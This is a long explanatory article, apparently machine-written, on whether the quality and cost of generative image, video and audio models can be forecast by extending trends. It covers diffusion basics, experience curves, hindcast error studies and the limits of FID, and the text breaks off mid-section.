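# Forecasting the quality of AI-generated images, video and audio from cost and performance trends

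## Generative media and what a forecast of its quality would have to predict

A generative media model is an AI system that produces images, video, speech or music, usually from a short written request called a prompt. Given the prompt "a lighthouse in fog, seen from a boat", for example, an image model produces a new picture within seconds. The output of these models has improved quickly since 2021, which raises the question of whether the improvement follows a regular trend. Analysts already forecast the cost of solar panels and memory chips by extending past trends. Whether they could forecast the quality of generated media the same way depends partly on what the models do and partly on what exactly has been improving.

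### How the models work

Many image models rest on a technique called diffusion, and the idea sounds backwards at first. Developers take a large collection of pictures and spoil them with random noise, something like television static. They spoil some lightly and others until nothing of the original remains. Each spoiled picture is a weighted mix:

noisy picture = a × original + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

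The picture is nearly clean when a is close to 1 and nearly pure static when a is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture and a number for how noisy it is, and predicts the noise. The developers know the right answer because they added the noise themselves. They score the prediction by its average squared error and adjust the network's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to make the next prediction slightly better. Training consists mostly of repeating this process.

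To make a new picture, the system reverses the procedure. It starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes a little of it, until a picture is left. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, used 1,000 levels of noise in training and 250 removal steps for each picture they tested.

So far nothing tells the network *what* to draw. For that, developers attach a description to each training picture, and now and then they blank it out, so that the network learns to work both with a description and without one. When a user asks for a picture, the network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the request and once without, and the system exaggerates the difference:

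estimate used = blank estimate + s × (prompted estimate − blank estimate), with s greater than 1

A larger s makes the image follow the request more closely. Peebles and Xie steered their models with category labels from a standard image dataset. A text-to-image model uses an encoded sentence instead.

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and running every step on all of them takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Peebles and Xie used a separate network to compress each picture into 4,096 numbers, did all the noising and denoising on those, and converted the result back into pixels at the end.

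Some image generators work more like language models than diffusion models. OpenAI's first DALL·E, which made text-to-image generation widely known, turned each caption into at most 256 symbols ("tokens") and each picture into 1,024 more, and learned to predict the whole string one token at a time (OpenAI, *DALL·E*, 2021). This method is slow for large pictures because doubling the width and height quadruples the number of tokens. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, gives 30 seconds on one graphics processor as an example for a single picture. In the opinion paper *Several questions of visual generation in 2024*, Gu (2024) argues that no network can learn the full variety of pictures in a single step, so developers have to split the job into smaller ones, which token prediction does by position in the picture and diffusion does by amount of noise.

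Video and audio generation can be split up in the same way. Gu describes video models that divide a clip first by time and then, within each stretch of time, by noise level or by patches of the picture. For audio, developers typically compress the signal into stacks of sixteen codes, and often train the generator mainly on the first eight. Video has the added difficulty that its frames must agree with one another. At the usual film rate of 24 frames per second, a thirty-second clip is 720 pictures in which the same face, coat and lamp must persist. Some newer systems produce picture and sound together, so that a door's slam matches its closing.

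*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The largest model that Peebles and Xie tested needs about 119 billion operations to process one compressed picture once. They compared their models after 400,000 training steps of 256 pictures each. Learning from a picture takes roughly three times as many operations as processing it, so training to that point required about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Generating a picture takes 250 steps with two estimates each, or some 59 trillion operations. Training the model therefore took about as much arithmetic as generating 600,000 pictures with it, far fewer than people now request from commercial systems.

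### What has changed since 2021

Five dated announcements, all from the developers themselves, give the size of the change.

- 5 January 2021: OpenAI presented DALL·E, a model with 12 billion parameters. The company trained it on 250 million pairs of pictures and captions, according to the accompanying paper, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), with the pictures at 256 by 256 pixels. It could draw a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green trousers, but the colours were prone to land on the wrong garments, and more often as the number of objects rose.
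- 31 July 2026: ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.5. As ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) sets out, the model makes thirty seconds of video with sound in one pass, up from fifteen in the version before.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5, and reported in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that it had cut waiting times by up to half against Images 2.0. The company's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* lists 3840 by 2160 pixels, the size of a 4K television picture, among the common output sizes.
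- 27 October 2026: Google DeepMind announced a system that generates worlds a user can move through in real time, with sound, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, describe as world simulation.
- 4 November 2026: OpenAI announced another image model, again 50% faster than the last, and in OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the number of images people make with its tools at 4 billion a week. Eight weeks earlier the company's figure had been "more than 3 billion".

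These launch announcements mix measurable claims with unmeasured ones. Anyone with an account can check pixel counts, video lengths and waiting times. "More natural lighting" and "follows editing instructions more reliably" may well be true too, but OpenAI's launch post gives no measurements for either, so a forecaster can't plot them. The newest product also doesn't represent the whole field. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), summarising another site's ranking, put the standard clip length in November at 15 to 30 seconds, while Google's *Gemini Omni* page offers ten.

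### What a trend forecast is

To make a simple trend forecast, a forecaster plots past values of a quantity, such as the price of one image, against either time or a measure of effort, such as training compute or the number of units ever produced. Experience curves, the best-known forecasts of the effort kind, plot cost against cumulative production. The forecaster then fits a line to the points, extends it beyond the last one, and draws a band around the extension to show how far off it might be. A good band is based on the line's past forecast errors and widens with distance, because a small error in the slope adds up year after year.

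The procedure does not explain why the data points fall where they do. That is its weakness, but also much of its appeal, because the forecaster needs no theory of which invention comes next.

Most of these graphs use logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the value by the same amount (10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding the same amount (10, 20, 30). Suppose a price starts at $100 and falls 20% a year, to $80, $64, $51 and $41. On ordinary axes the curve flattens, so progress appears to be slowing even though the rate is constant. On a logarithmic price axis the same prices fall on a straight line, which is easier to fit and extend, and any real slowdown shows up as a bend. When effort is on the horizontal axis, forecasters usually make both axes logarithmic. A rule of the form cost = a × effort^(−b) then becomes log cost = log a − b × log effort, which is a straight line with slope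 −b.

Logarithmic axes can also make a forecast look more precise than it is. A band that looks narrow and even may run from half the central forecast to double it, so a central forecast of $1 has a range of 50 cents to $2.

Image size is a convenient test case because it is one of the few items on the list above that anyone can count. DALL·E's 256 by 256 images had 65,536 pixels in January 2021, and a 3840 by 2160 image in September 2026 has about 8.3 million, 127 times as many. A trend line between those two points doubles the pixel count roughly every ten months, and three more years at that rate would give images of about 108 million pixels. But about four of the seven doublings came in the first fifteen months, by the time OpenAI followed up with DALL·E 2 in April 2022, which made images 1,024 pixels on a side. A line from DALL·E 2 to September 2026 doubles only about every eighteen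 months, which gives about 34 million pixels after three years. The choice of end date also matters, because OpenAI already allowed 3840 by 2160 for its April 2026 model, though it classed anything above 2560 by 1440 as experimental.

The three data points yield two forecasts that differ by a factor of three, and the record is too short to tell which is more reliable. Both forecasts predict only pixel count, and a 108-million-pixel image can still get its prompt wrong, for example by showing a hedgehog in the wrong trousers.

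### Three forecasts that people run together

The question "How good will AI images be in three years?" combines at least three questions, each of which needs its own measure.

One is what a given quality will cost. The forecaster fixes a standard, such as pictures as good as the best of early 2026, and tracks what it costs to get one. The price of the newest model is a different series and can move differently. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens of image output for GPT Image 2.5 Flare, and its *gpt image 2.5 flare* page lists the same token rates for the older GPT Image 2. OpenAI presents Flare as the better model, so the price of the old quality may have dropped even though the token rates did not. That is uncertain because the cost of a picture also depends on how many tokens it uses, and OpenAI warns that its calculator for the old model does not estimate token use for the new one.

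A forecast could also predict how good the best output will be, whatever it costs. This is what people usually have in mind when they compare a 2021 picture with a recent one. Such a forecast needs a scale for quality, and both candidates have problems: FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, and ratings from blind votes between pairs of outputs. It also needs a rule for how the best output is selected. The samples OpenAI showed for each caption in 2021 were the top 32 of 512 attempts, as ranked by a second model. If a model gets a caption right only once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one correct picture among 512 is still above 99%. The model's best output can therefore look excellent even if the model is close to useless for someone who generates only one picture.

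That person cares about the third forecast, which is when a system will do a named task reliably. "Reliably" needs a numerical threshold, such as success on nine out of ten first attempts, and the success rate can change very differently from average quality. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* includes a demonstration prompt for a video with 26 unusual objects, one for each letter of the alphabet, each with a matching handwritten label and shown for about nine frames. Suppose a model gets each letter right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent. It would then get all 26 right in about 6% of attempts. At 95% per letter the figure is 26%, and at 99% it is 77%. Modest, steady gains per letter therefore produce a sharp rise in fully correct videos, and someone who watched only the finished videos would see years of failure and then a breakthrough. The independence assumption is crude,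 since a model that misreads the prompt will probably get several letters wrong at once, but a forecast of this kind still seems to need this calculation.

Price, the quality of the best output, and reliability need not improve together. Prices could keep falling for years after the best output had stopped improving noticeably, and models could remain unreliable at a task even while prices fell and the best output improved.

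Discussions of AI tend to skip these distinctions. A common saying is that today's output is the worst it will ever be. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* calls DALL·E's early pictures "fascinating oddities" and today's "production assets", and sums up OpenAI's bet as "more images, faster, better, cheaper, everywhere". Speed, quality and cost are separate trends. The saying covers all three but gives no measure or date that could prove it wrong. The following sections supply some measures and dates, and test the saying against the record of trend forecasts for other technologies and the data on generative media.

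## Experience curves and time trends, and how well they have forecast other technologies

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that every time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour that went into one more aircraft fell by the same fraction. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, counts this among several independent discoveries of the same kind of curve, others of which came from studies of memory, telegraph operators and rats in mazes. Analysts later widened Wright's finding from labour to cost, and from aircraft to manufactured goods in general. They now call it Wright's law, or the experience curve. It is a rule of the effort kind, with cumulative production as the effort:

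cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production (every unit made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Analysts call the fractional fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), the learning rate.

With a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b = 0.32 and the slope on a graph with two logarithmic axes is −0.32. After ten doublings of cumulative production, the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of what it was. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024, and how long that takes depends on how much of the product already exists. A manufacturer that has made 100 units has to reach about 100,000, which might take a few years, while one that has made a billion has to reach about a trillion. A new product can therefore get cheaper much faster than an established one with the same learning rate.

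The other rule ignores production altogether. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that computer power per dollar was growing exponentially, as Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* puts it. The generalised Moore's law applies the same form to the cost of anything:

cost = c × e^(−μt)

Here t is time in years, c is the cost at the start and μ is the yearly rate of decline. With μ = 0.10 the cost falls by about 9.5% every year, however many units anyone makes.

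If Wright's law describes a real cause, a government that orders more solar panels at today's high price brings the price down sooner, but if the cost simply falls over time, the extra orders have no effect on later prices.

### Why the two rules usually give the same forecast

Given how different the rules are, a few decades of data ought to be enough to tell them apart. Usually they aren't, for a reason that Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, at a rate g:

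x = A × e^(gt)

Solving for time gives t = ln(x/A) / g. Putting that into the time trend gives

cost = c × e^(−(μ/g) × ln(x/A)) = c × (x/A)^(−μ/g)

If a technology's cost falls exponentially at rate μ while its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, its cost will follow both Moore's law and Wright's law, with a Wright exponent of b = μ/g.

For solar panels, the experience exponent calculated from time trends closely matches the one fitted directly. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used 41 years of data in which prices fell at a rate of μ = 0.121 and cumulative production grew at g = 0.318. Dividing μ by g gives 0.38. Fitting the experience curve directly also gave b = 0.38, a learning rate of 23%.

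Cumulative production also smooths out good and bad years because it is a running total. In the same dataset, the yearly growth of magnesium production fluctuated about three times as widely as the growth of its cumulative total. When a total grows smoothly and exponentially, its logarithm rises in a nearly straight line over time, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of the total from the effect of the date.

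The fitted learning rate can include the effects of causes unrelated to production. Lafond and colleagues' series for American milk is an extreme case. It tracks a measure of performance instead of a cost, and gives b = 2.6, or a learning rate of 83%. That rate implies a sixfold improvement with each doubling of cumulative production, but we should not expect doubling production to bring that much improvement by itself. Cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year, so one doubling takes about a century, and the formula attributes a century of improvement from all causes to that doubling.

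Economists including William Nordhaus have argued that cost may also drive production, because people buy more when prices fall. Suppose a cost falls at μ = 0.10 a year only because another industry keeps supplying better materials, and buyers purchase 3% more for every 1% drop in price. Production then grows at 0.30 a year, and cumulative production soon does too. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production on logarithmic scales would find a straight line with b = 0.33 and infer a learning rate of 21%, although making more units had no effect on the cost.

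Separating the effect of experience from that of time requires a period when something other than price set the level of production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2020; journal version 2022) uses American military production in the Second World War, when demand for weapons depended little on their falling cost. Production, cumulative production and time were also less closely correlated than usual in those years. Both versions attribute the fall in unit costs about equally to growing experience and to a separate time trend. If that split holds in general, which one wartime economy can't establish, a product with a measured learning rate of 20% would get only about 10% cheaper from each extra doubling of cumulative production that a subsidy pays for.

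Another objection to Wright's law is that technologies can improve before anyone produces much. Lafond and colleagues (2017) cite work by Funk and Magee, who noted large improvements in technologies with little accumulated production experience. They also cite a later study by Magee and others, who used yearly patent output as the measure of experience and found that costs kept falling exponentially even where patenting did not grow exponentially. Wright's law can't describe a technology that improves in the laboratory, because cumulative production has barely changed. A time trend can describe that improvement, though it gives no reason why it should continue.

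As long as production keeps growing at its old rate, experience curves and time trends give about the same forecast, so whether production causes the improvement may matter little to a forecaster who only wants to extend the trend. That question becomes urgent when somebody plans to change the growth rate, or when growth has to slow.

### Testing six rules on 62 technologies

The standard way to test how well either rule forecasts is a hindcast. The analyst picks a past year, say 1980, fits the rule only to data from before that year, forecasts every later year in the series and compares the forecasts with what happened. The analyst then repeats the process for 1981. A rule with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any past data, so a hindcast tests it on later data that weren't used in the fit.

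*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for forecasting cost, using data on 62 technologies, from chemicals and computer hardware to energy and beer. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of unbroken yearly data on both cost and production.

| Rule | Cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
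| Wright with a one-year lag | Cumulative production up to last year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind Wright, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped after large, erratic errors |

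Adding terms to the rules made their forecasts worse. The Nordhaus rule, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast badly outside the fitted years, because these two variables move so closely together that short series can't separate their effects. In Goddard's rule, progress comes from economies of scale, meaning that a bigger factory makes cheaper goods regardless of its history. It forecast only a little worse than Wright's rule, so Nagy and colleagues concluded that scale explains much of the predictability and that learning adds some.

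They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the real and predicted costs, so a forecast of double the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half. Across 37,745 errors, the square root of the error grew roughly linearly with the number of years ahead, starting at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the rule, and rising by about 0.025 a year. In terms of cost, a typical forecast was off by about 10% one year ahead, a factor of 1.5 at ten years and a factor of nearly 3 at twenty.

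The spread around those averages is large. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the rules, and beer, sodium and cane sugar were among the easiest to forecast. The accuracy of a new forecast therefore depends much more on how erratic the technology is than on whether the forecaster uses Wright's law or Moore's law.

The comparison also gives Wright's law an advantage, because the law predicts cost from cumulative production and a hindcast uses the actual production figures for the years being forecast. Someone making a real forecast has to estimate future production too, and any error in that estimate adds to the error in the cost forecast.

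### How wide the error band should be

An average error for 62 technologies doesn't tell a forecaster how far to trust one line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out an error band for each technology from its own history. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year − μ + noise

The noise is a random yearly shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each shock shifts the cost permanently, so next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. The older way of fitting a trend treats a bad year as a temporary departure, after which the cost soon returns to the trend line.

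The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes, then extends it τ years ahead. Two things go wrong along the way. New shocks pile up, one for each future year, and because independent variances add, they contribute K² × τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly off. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that mistake by τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives the variance of the forecast error in log cost:

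K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first part grows at a constant rate and the second at an increasing rate. They are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon τ is longer than the period m covered by the data, most of the forecast's uncertainty comes from the slope.

As an example with invented inputs, suppose K = 0.3, so that a typical shock leaves the cost about a third above or a quarter below the trend's prediction. The forecaster is looking three years ahead and has data on five past changes. Then τ + τ²/m = 3 + 9/5 = 4.8, the variance is 0.09 × 4.8 = 0.43, and the standard deviation is 0.66. Two standard deviations, which should cover about 95% of outcomes, are 1.31 in logarithms, and e^1.31 is about 3.7. The cost could therefore turn out 3.7 times higher or lower than the central forecast. With only two past changes, the sum is 3 + 9/2 = 7.5 and the factor rises to about 5.2.

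This table repeats the calculation for other cases, all with K = 0.3. Each entry is the factor by which the cost could be above or below the central forecast.

| Years ahead | 2 past changes | 5 past changes | 15 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 12 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 104 | 27 | 12 |

For next year's cost the length of the record hardly matters. For a ten-year forecast it is decisive.

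K = 0.3 is high, but a fast-moving technology can easily reach it. Farmer and Lafond put K at 0.02 for milk, 0.15 for solar panels, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Across their technologies, K rises with the speed of improvement, μ, and their fitted line is K = 0.02 + 0.76μ. On that line, a technology with K = 0.3 gets about 31% cheaper each year, so its central forecast for three years out is a third of today's cost. With five past changes, the band around that forecast runs from 9% of today's cost to 23% above today's cost. The technology might therefore be more expensive in three years than it is now, within the ordinary range of error.

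The simple formula is also too optimistic, partly because it assumes that the forecaster knows K. K is estimated from the same few changes as the slope, and a handful of changes may vary little by chance. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which has fatter tails when data are scarce. With five past changes, a 95% band must extend 2.8 standard deviations either way instead of 2, and the band in the example grows from a factor of 3.7 to about 6.2. With two past changes it must extend 12.7 standard deviations, which gives a factor of more than 30,000 either way, too wide to be useful. The figure of 5.2 holds only if the forecaster takes K from another source, such as similar technologies with longer records.

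Shocks are also not independent from year to year. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using five past changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. They attributed this to autocorrelation, in which one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, and added a term for it that brought the predictions into line. In the example, that term widens the band from 3.7 to about 5.1 times, even if the forecaster knows K.

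The method is still useful with a long enough record. Using 33 years of solar data, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their forecast errors also shrank about as much as the formula predicts when they lengthened the record from four past changes to sixteen, which suggests that the underlying rates of progress are fairly stable.

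### Testing the error bands for Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues carried the method over to the experience curve, with 51 technologies. Instead of regressing the level of cost on the level of cumulative production, they related the yearly *changes*:

change in log cost = −b × change in log cumulative production + noise

They did this because two quantities that both trend steadily will correlate even if they are unrelated. The usual regression showed signs of that problem in about half of the technologies they studied.

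The error variance has the same two parts as before. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the variance is exactly K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is now the noise around the experience curve. Otherwise, the second part is proportional to the square of the ratio of future to past growth. If production grows twice as fast in the coming years as it did in the years the forecaster used, the second part quadruples, and the three-year band in the example widens from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of 6.8. Faster growth moves a product down its experience curve sooner, but it also magnifies any error in the estimated slope.

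To test the bands, they divided each hindcast error by the size the theory predicted. If the theory is right, the scaled errors for beer, polystyrene and memory chips should all follow one known distribution, and the analyst can pool them. They also simulated many datasets with the same structure that obeyed Wright's law, and ran the same hindcasts on those. The real errors were compatible with the simulated ones. Wright's law forecast only slightly better than the time trend, even when given the true future production figures.

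Lafond and colleagues used a single autocorrelation value, 0.19, for every technology in their test. Other ways of choosing it gave values around 0.4 and different answers for different record lengths, which they took as a sign that the model isn't quite right. They also say that they tested only whether the errors are compatible with a genuine experience curve, and did not try to rule out a spurious one.

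### Which technologies the error rates come from

These datasets cover only technologies that survived. Nagy and colleagues tested technologies that had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data and a functional unit that stayed the same throughout. A functional unit is the thing whose cost the analyst tracks, such as a watt of solar capacity or a ton of aluminium. These criteria excluded products that failed within ten years and products that changed too much to have a consistent unit.

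Farmer and Lafond narrowed the field further, from 66 technologies to 53, by removing those whose improvement was not statistically significant, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement on the full record, and a forecaster at the start of that record doesn't know whether the technology will improve. To some extent, then, the measured errors are those of a forecaster who already knows that the trend will last. Farmer and Lafond's basic results barely changed when they left out various series, so the problem may be modest within the dataset, but those trials can't show what would happen with technologies that never entered it.

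Lafond and colleagues took their series from published experience curves, which they think probably gives the dataset a strong sample bias. They also think the early estimates that costs fall 20% with every doubling of cumulative production are almost surely a result of such bias.

Some of the functional units are also poor, which probably makes the forecasts look worse than they would with better units. Farmer and Lafond give the example of television sets, which improved enormously over the years while the dataset counted each as one television. A falling price per set understates how fast televisions improved, and uneven jumps in quality add noise to the series. They wanted to adjust for this, but dropping every questionable case would have left little data.

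### Experts, and forecasts made since

An error of a factor of three is no worse than some other forecasts have had. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were consistently too low by about that much.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared four statistical methods, each based on Wright's law or the time trend, with expert elicitations, which are structured surveys in which specialists give a range of likely future costs. They generated forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies and checked them against actual 2019 costs. The statistical ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The central statistical forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology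 cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a climate research centre that took part in the work. The experts also generally gave narrower ranges for 2030, so overconfidence seems to be at least as much of a problem for them as inaccurate central forecasts.

Both approaches were too pessimistic, though, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. This is weak evidence that trend models understate progress in general, because all six are energy technologies, the forecasts covered at most ten years, and the same policy and market changes probably lowered the costs of several of them together. In Farmer and Lafond's broader dataset, the long-range errors leaned the other way, with progress a little slower than predicted, although few of their series were long enough to test that. Neither result is a good reason to shift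 the central forecast.

Later work has mostly supported the method, at least for energy. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used it to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels, and noted that most energy-economy models had overestimated the future cost of renewables. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that real costs have so far typically stayed inside the method's 95% bands. This is a modest achievement because the bands are wide, but real costs often fell outside the experts' ranges.

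A technology's total cost can also fall when part of it doesn't. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the investment cost of solar and wind power into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs haven't fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect solar power to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, and wind power to cost about $43 and keep falling towards a floor of about $35.

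Such a floor is hard to see early on. If $80 of a $100 cost falls by 20% a year and the other $20 never changes, the total drops 16% in the first year, 15% in the second and 14% in the third, which looks almost like a straight line on a graph. By the tenth year it drops only 7%. A forecaster with three years of totals would extend the line and eventually predict a cost below $20.

The two rules may also start to give different forecasts for solar power. If solar and wind kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. The time trend ignores this slowdown and gives the $8 above, while Wright's law, with slower growth in production, gives $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider it an open question which rule to use, and the gap between the two forecasts is still small compared with the uncertainty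 in either.

Learning rates can also change over time. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely since the start of the space age, but a statistical test suggests that learning sped up around 2010. A forecaster in 2009, even with half a century of data, would have underestimated how fast costs would fall with experience. Forecasts can also be wrong when the learning rate is right. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that, for electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen), the same learning rate produces materially different forecasts depending on whether one region or design learns from another's production.

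### What a technology needs before these error rates apply

An experience curve requires a unit that stays the same over time. A watt of solar capacity is the same unit today as in 1980, but a generated image is more like a television set, because images from 2021 and 2026 each count as one even if their quality differs. A forecaster would first have to hold quality fixed, and prices at a fixed quality may or may not follow an experience curve. Prices must also track production costs. Lafond and colleagues warn that many of their series record prices, and that a seller may temporarily set a low price to win customers.

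The series also has to be long enough. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the average squared error, measured against an estimated K, works only with at least four yearly changes, and the technologies that Nagy and colleagues tested had at least ten years of data. With a shorter series, the forecaster has to borrow K from other technologies. That relies on what Nagy and colleagues call their key postulate, that one general process generates the costs of all technologies and only its parameters differ. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a more careful way to borrow a learning rate. Experts rate how complex and how customised a design is, and the analyst then looks up the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar, wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped the real ones by 83 to 100%,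 so experts seem to be better at judging a design than at predicting its price.

The quantity must also be able to keep changing by a fixed percentage, as a cost can by halving repeatedly. A score out of 100 can't keep doubling, and is more likely to follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. Farmer and Lafond tested only unit costs, so their error rates don't carry over to quality scores until someone runs the same hindcasts on scores.

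Conditions must also stay roughly the same. Novikov points out that a learning curve assumes constant surroundings and an unchanging goal, and that quite different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, including the scaling laws that relate a neural network's error to its training. A good fit therefore doesn't show which change in conditions would break the trend. Some breaks are tolerable, because Farmer and Lafond's data contain several and the measured forecast errors already include their effects. A forecaster only has to assume that the new technology will break its trend no more often or more sharply than the old ones did.

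Wright's law also requires a count of cumulative production that keeps growing. Lafond and colleagues left out DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it, and electric cookers because production had not grown. Where the early years were missing, they estimated the starting total by dividing the first recorded year's output by its growth rate. For example, if output was 10 million units and growing at 50% a year, they would estimate that 20 million had been made before. For a new product with several makers and no public production figures, a forecaster can't make even that estimate and has only the time trend to work with.

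## Which measures of quality can carry a trend

A quality score can replace cost in a time trend only if equal steps in the score mean equal gains, the scale leaves room for further progress, and scores from different years are comparable, as inflation-adjusted dollars are. Quality scores often lack at least one of these properties. A ten-point gain may be obvious to viewers at one end of a scale and invisible at the other, the scale may have a best possible value, and a score from 2021 may come from a test no longer in use.

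### How to compute an FID

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of pictures, usually 50,000 generated ones and a large collection of real photographs. It is a property of a whole set, so no single picture has an FID. The calculation has four steps:

1. Feed every picture in both sets to Inception-V3, a network that Google researchers trained in 2015 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Stop just before the network chooses a category, and keep the 2,048 numbers ("features") it has computed by then.
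2. Average each feature over all the pictures in a set. This gives one list of 2,048 averages per set, μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Work out how much each feature varies within a set, and how strongly each pair of features varies together. This gives one square table per set, the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂.
4. Combine the results:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr means the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose a feature has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 over the real photographs, and 0.4 and 0.1 over the generated pictures. The distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. FID measures variety as well as appearance, so a model that draws the same excellent picture every time gets a bad FID.

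Even a perfect generator would get an FID above zero, as would a second set of real photographs, because any two finite sets have slightly different averages and covariances by chance. The formula squares these differences, so they add up instead of cancelling. With 2,048 features, there are about two million covariances to estimate. In the simplest case, where the features are independent and equally variable, two sets of N pictures from the same source have an expected FID of roughly 2,100,000/N times the variance of one feature. Inception's features overlap heavily, so the real constant is different, but doubling the number of pictures still roughly halves this floor. An FID from 10,000 pictures therefore has a floor about five times as high as one from 50,000, so the two don't belong on the same graph.

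The floor also varies by model. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) cite a proof by Chong and Forsyth that the error from a finite sample depends on the model, so sampling error alone can make two models swap places in a ranking. Gu adds that the FID formula assumes the features follow a normal distribution, which they don't.

A floor in FID makes steady progress appear to slow. Suppose the true distance between a developer's pictures and real ones halves every year, from 32 to 16, 8, 4 and 2, while the floor adds 2 to every measurement. The published FIDs would be 34, 18, 10, 6 and 4, and the yearly improvement would appear to fall from 47% to 33%. A forecaster can correct for this by measuring the floor as the FID between two sets of real photographs, each the same size as the test sets, or by computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample.

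A model can also score below the floor by copying the reference photographs. An exact copy would score zero, better than a fresh set of real pictures. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) found in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* that diffusion models do memorise their training pictures when they have too few.

The strongest argument for using FID to measure a trend is that it always uses the same 2015 network. Anyone can run that network on this year's pictures and compare the results with a decade of published numbers. The drawback is the network's age. The standard procedure resizes every picture to 299 by 299 pixels, so nearly all the growth in image size since DALL·E has no effect on FID. Because the network was built to recognise objects, it may also produce almost the same features for a shop sign with correct spelling and one with nonsense on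 it.

FID scores are also comparable only if everyone prepares the images the same way. Dufour and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of resizing method or JPEG compression can shift FID by as much as the improvements researchers report. Other work they cite found that diffusion models score worse on FID than in human evaluations. An FID series that runs from older image generators to diffusion models would therefore understate the improvement.

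There is no good reason to think that a fall in FID from 40 to 35 looks as large to a viewer as a fall from 10 to 5. FID can even change because of differences too small to see.

### How much of an FID gain is luck

Researchers usually train a model once and publish one FID. Dufour and colleagues asked how much that number would change if they trained the same model again. They trained several hundred networks on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and in the main experiment changed only the random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator. In training, the seeds determine the network's initial parameters, the order of the pictures and the noise added to each one. In generation, they determine the noise each picture starts from.

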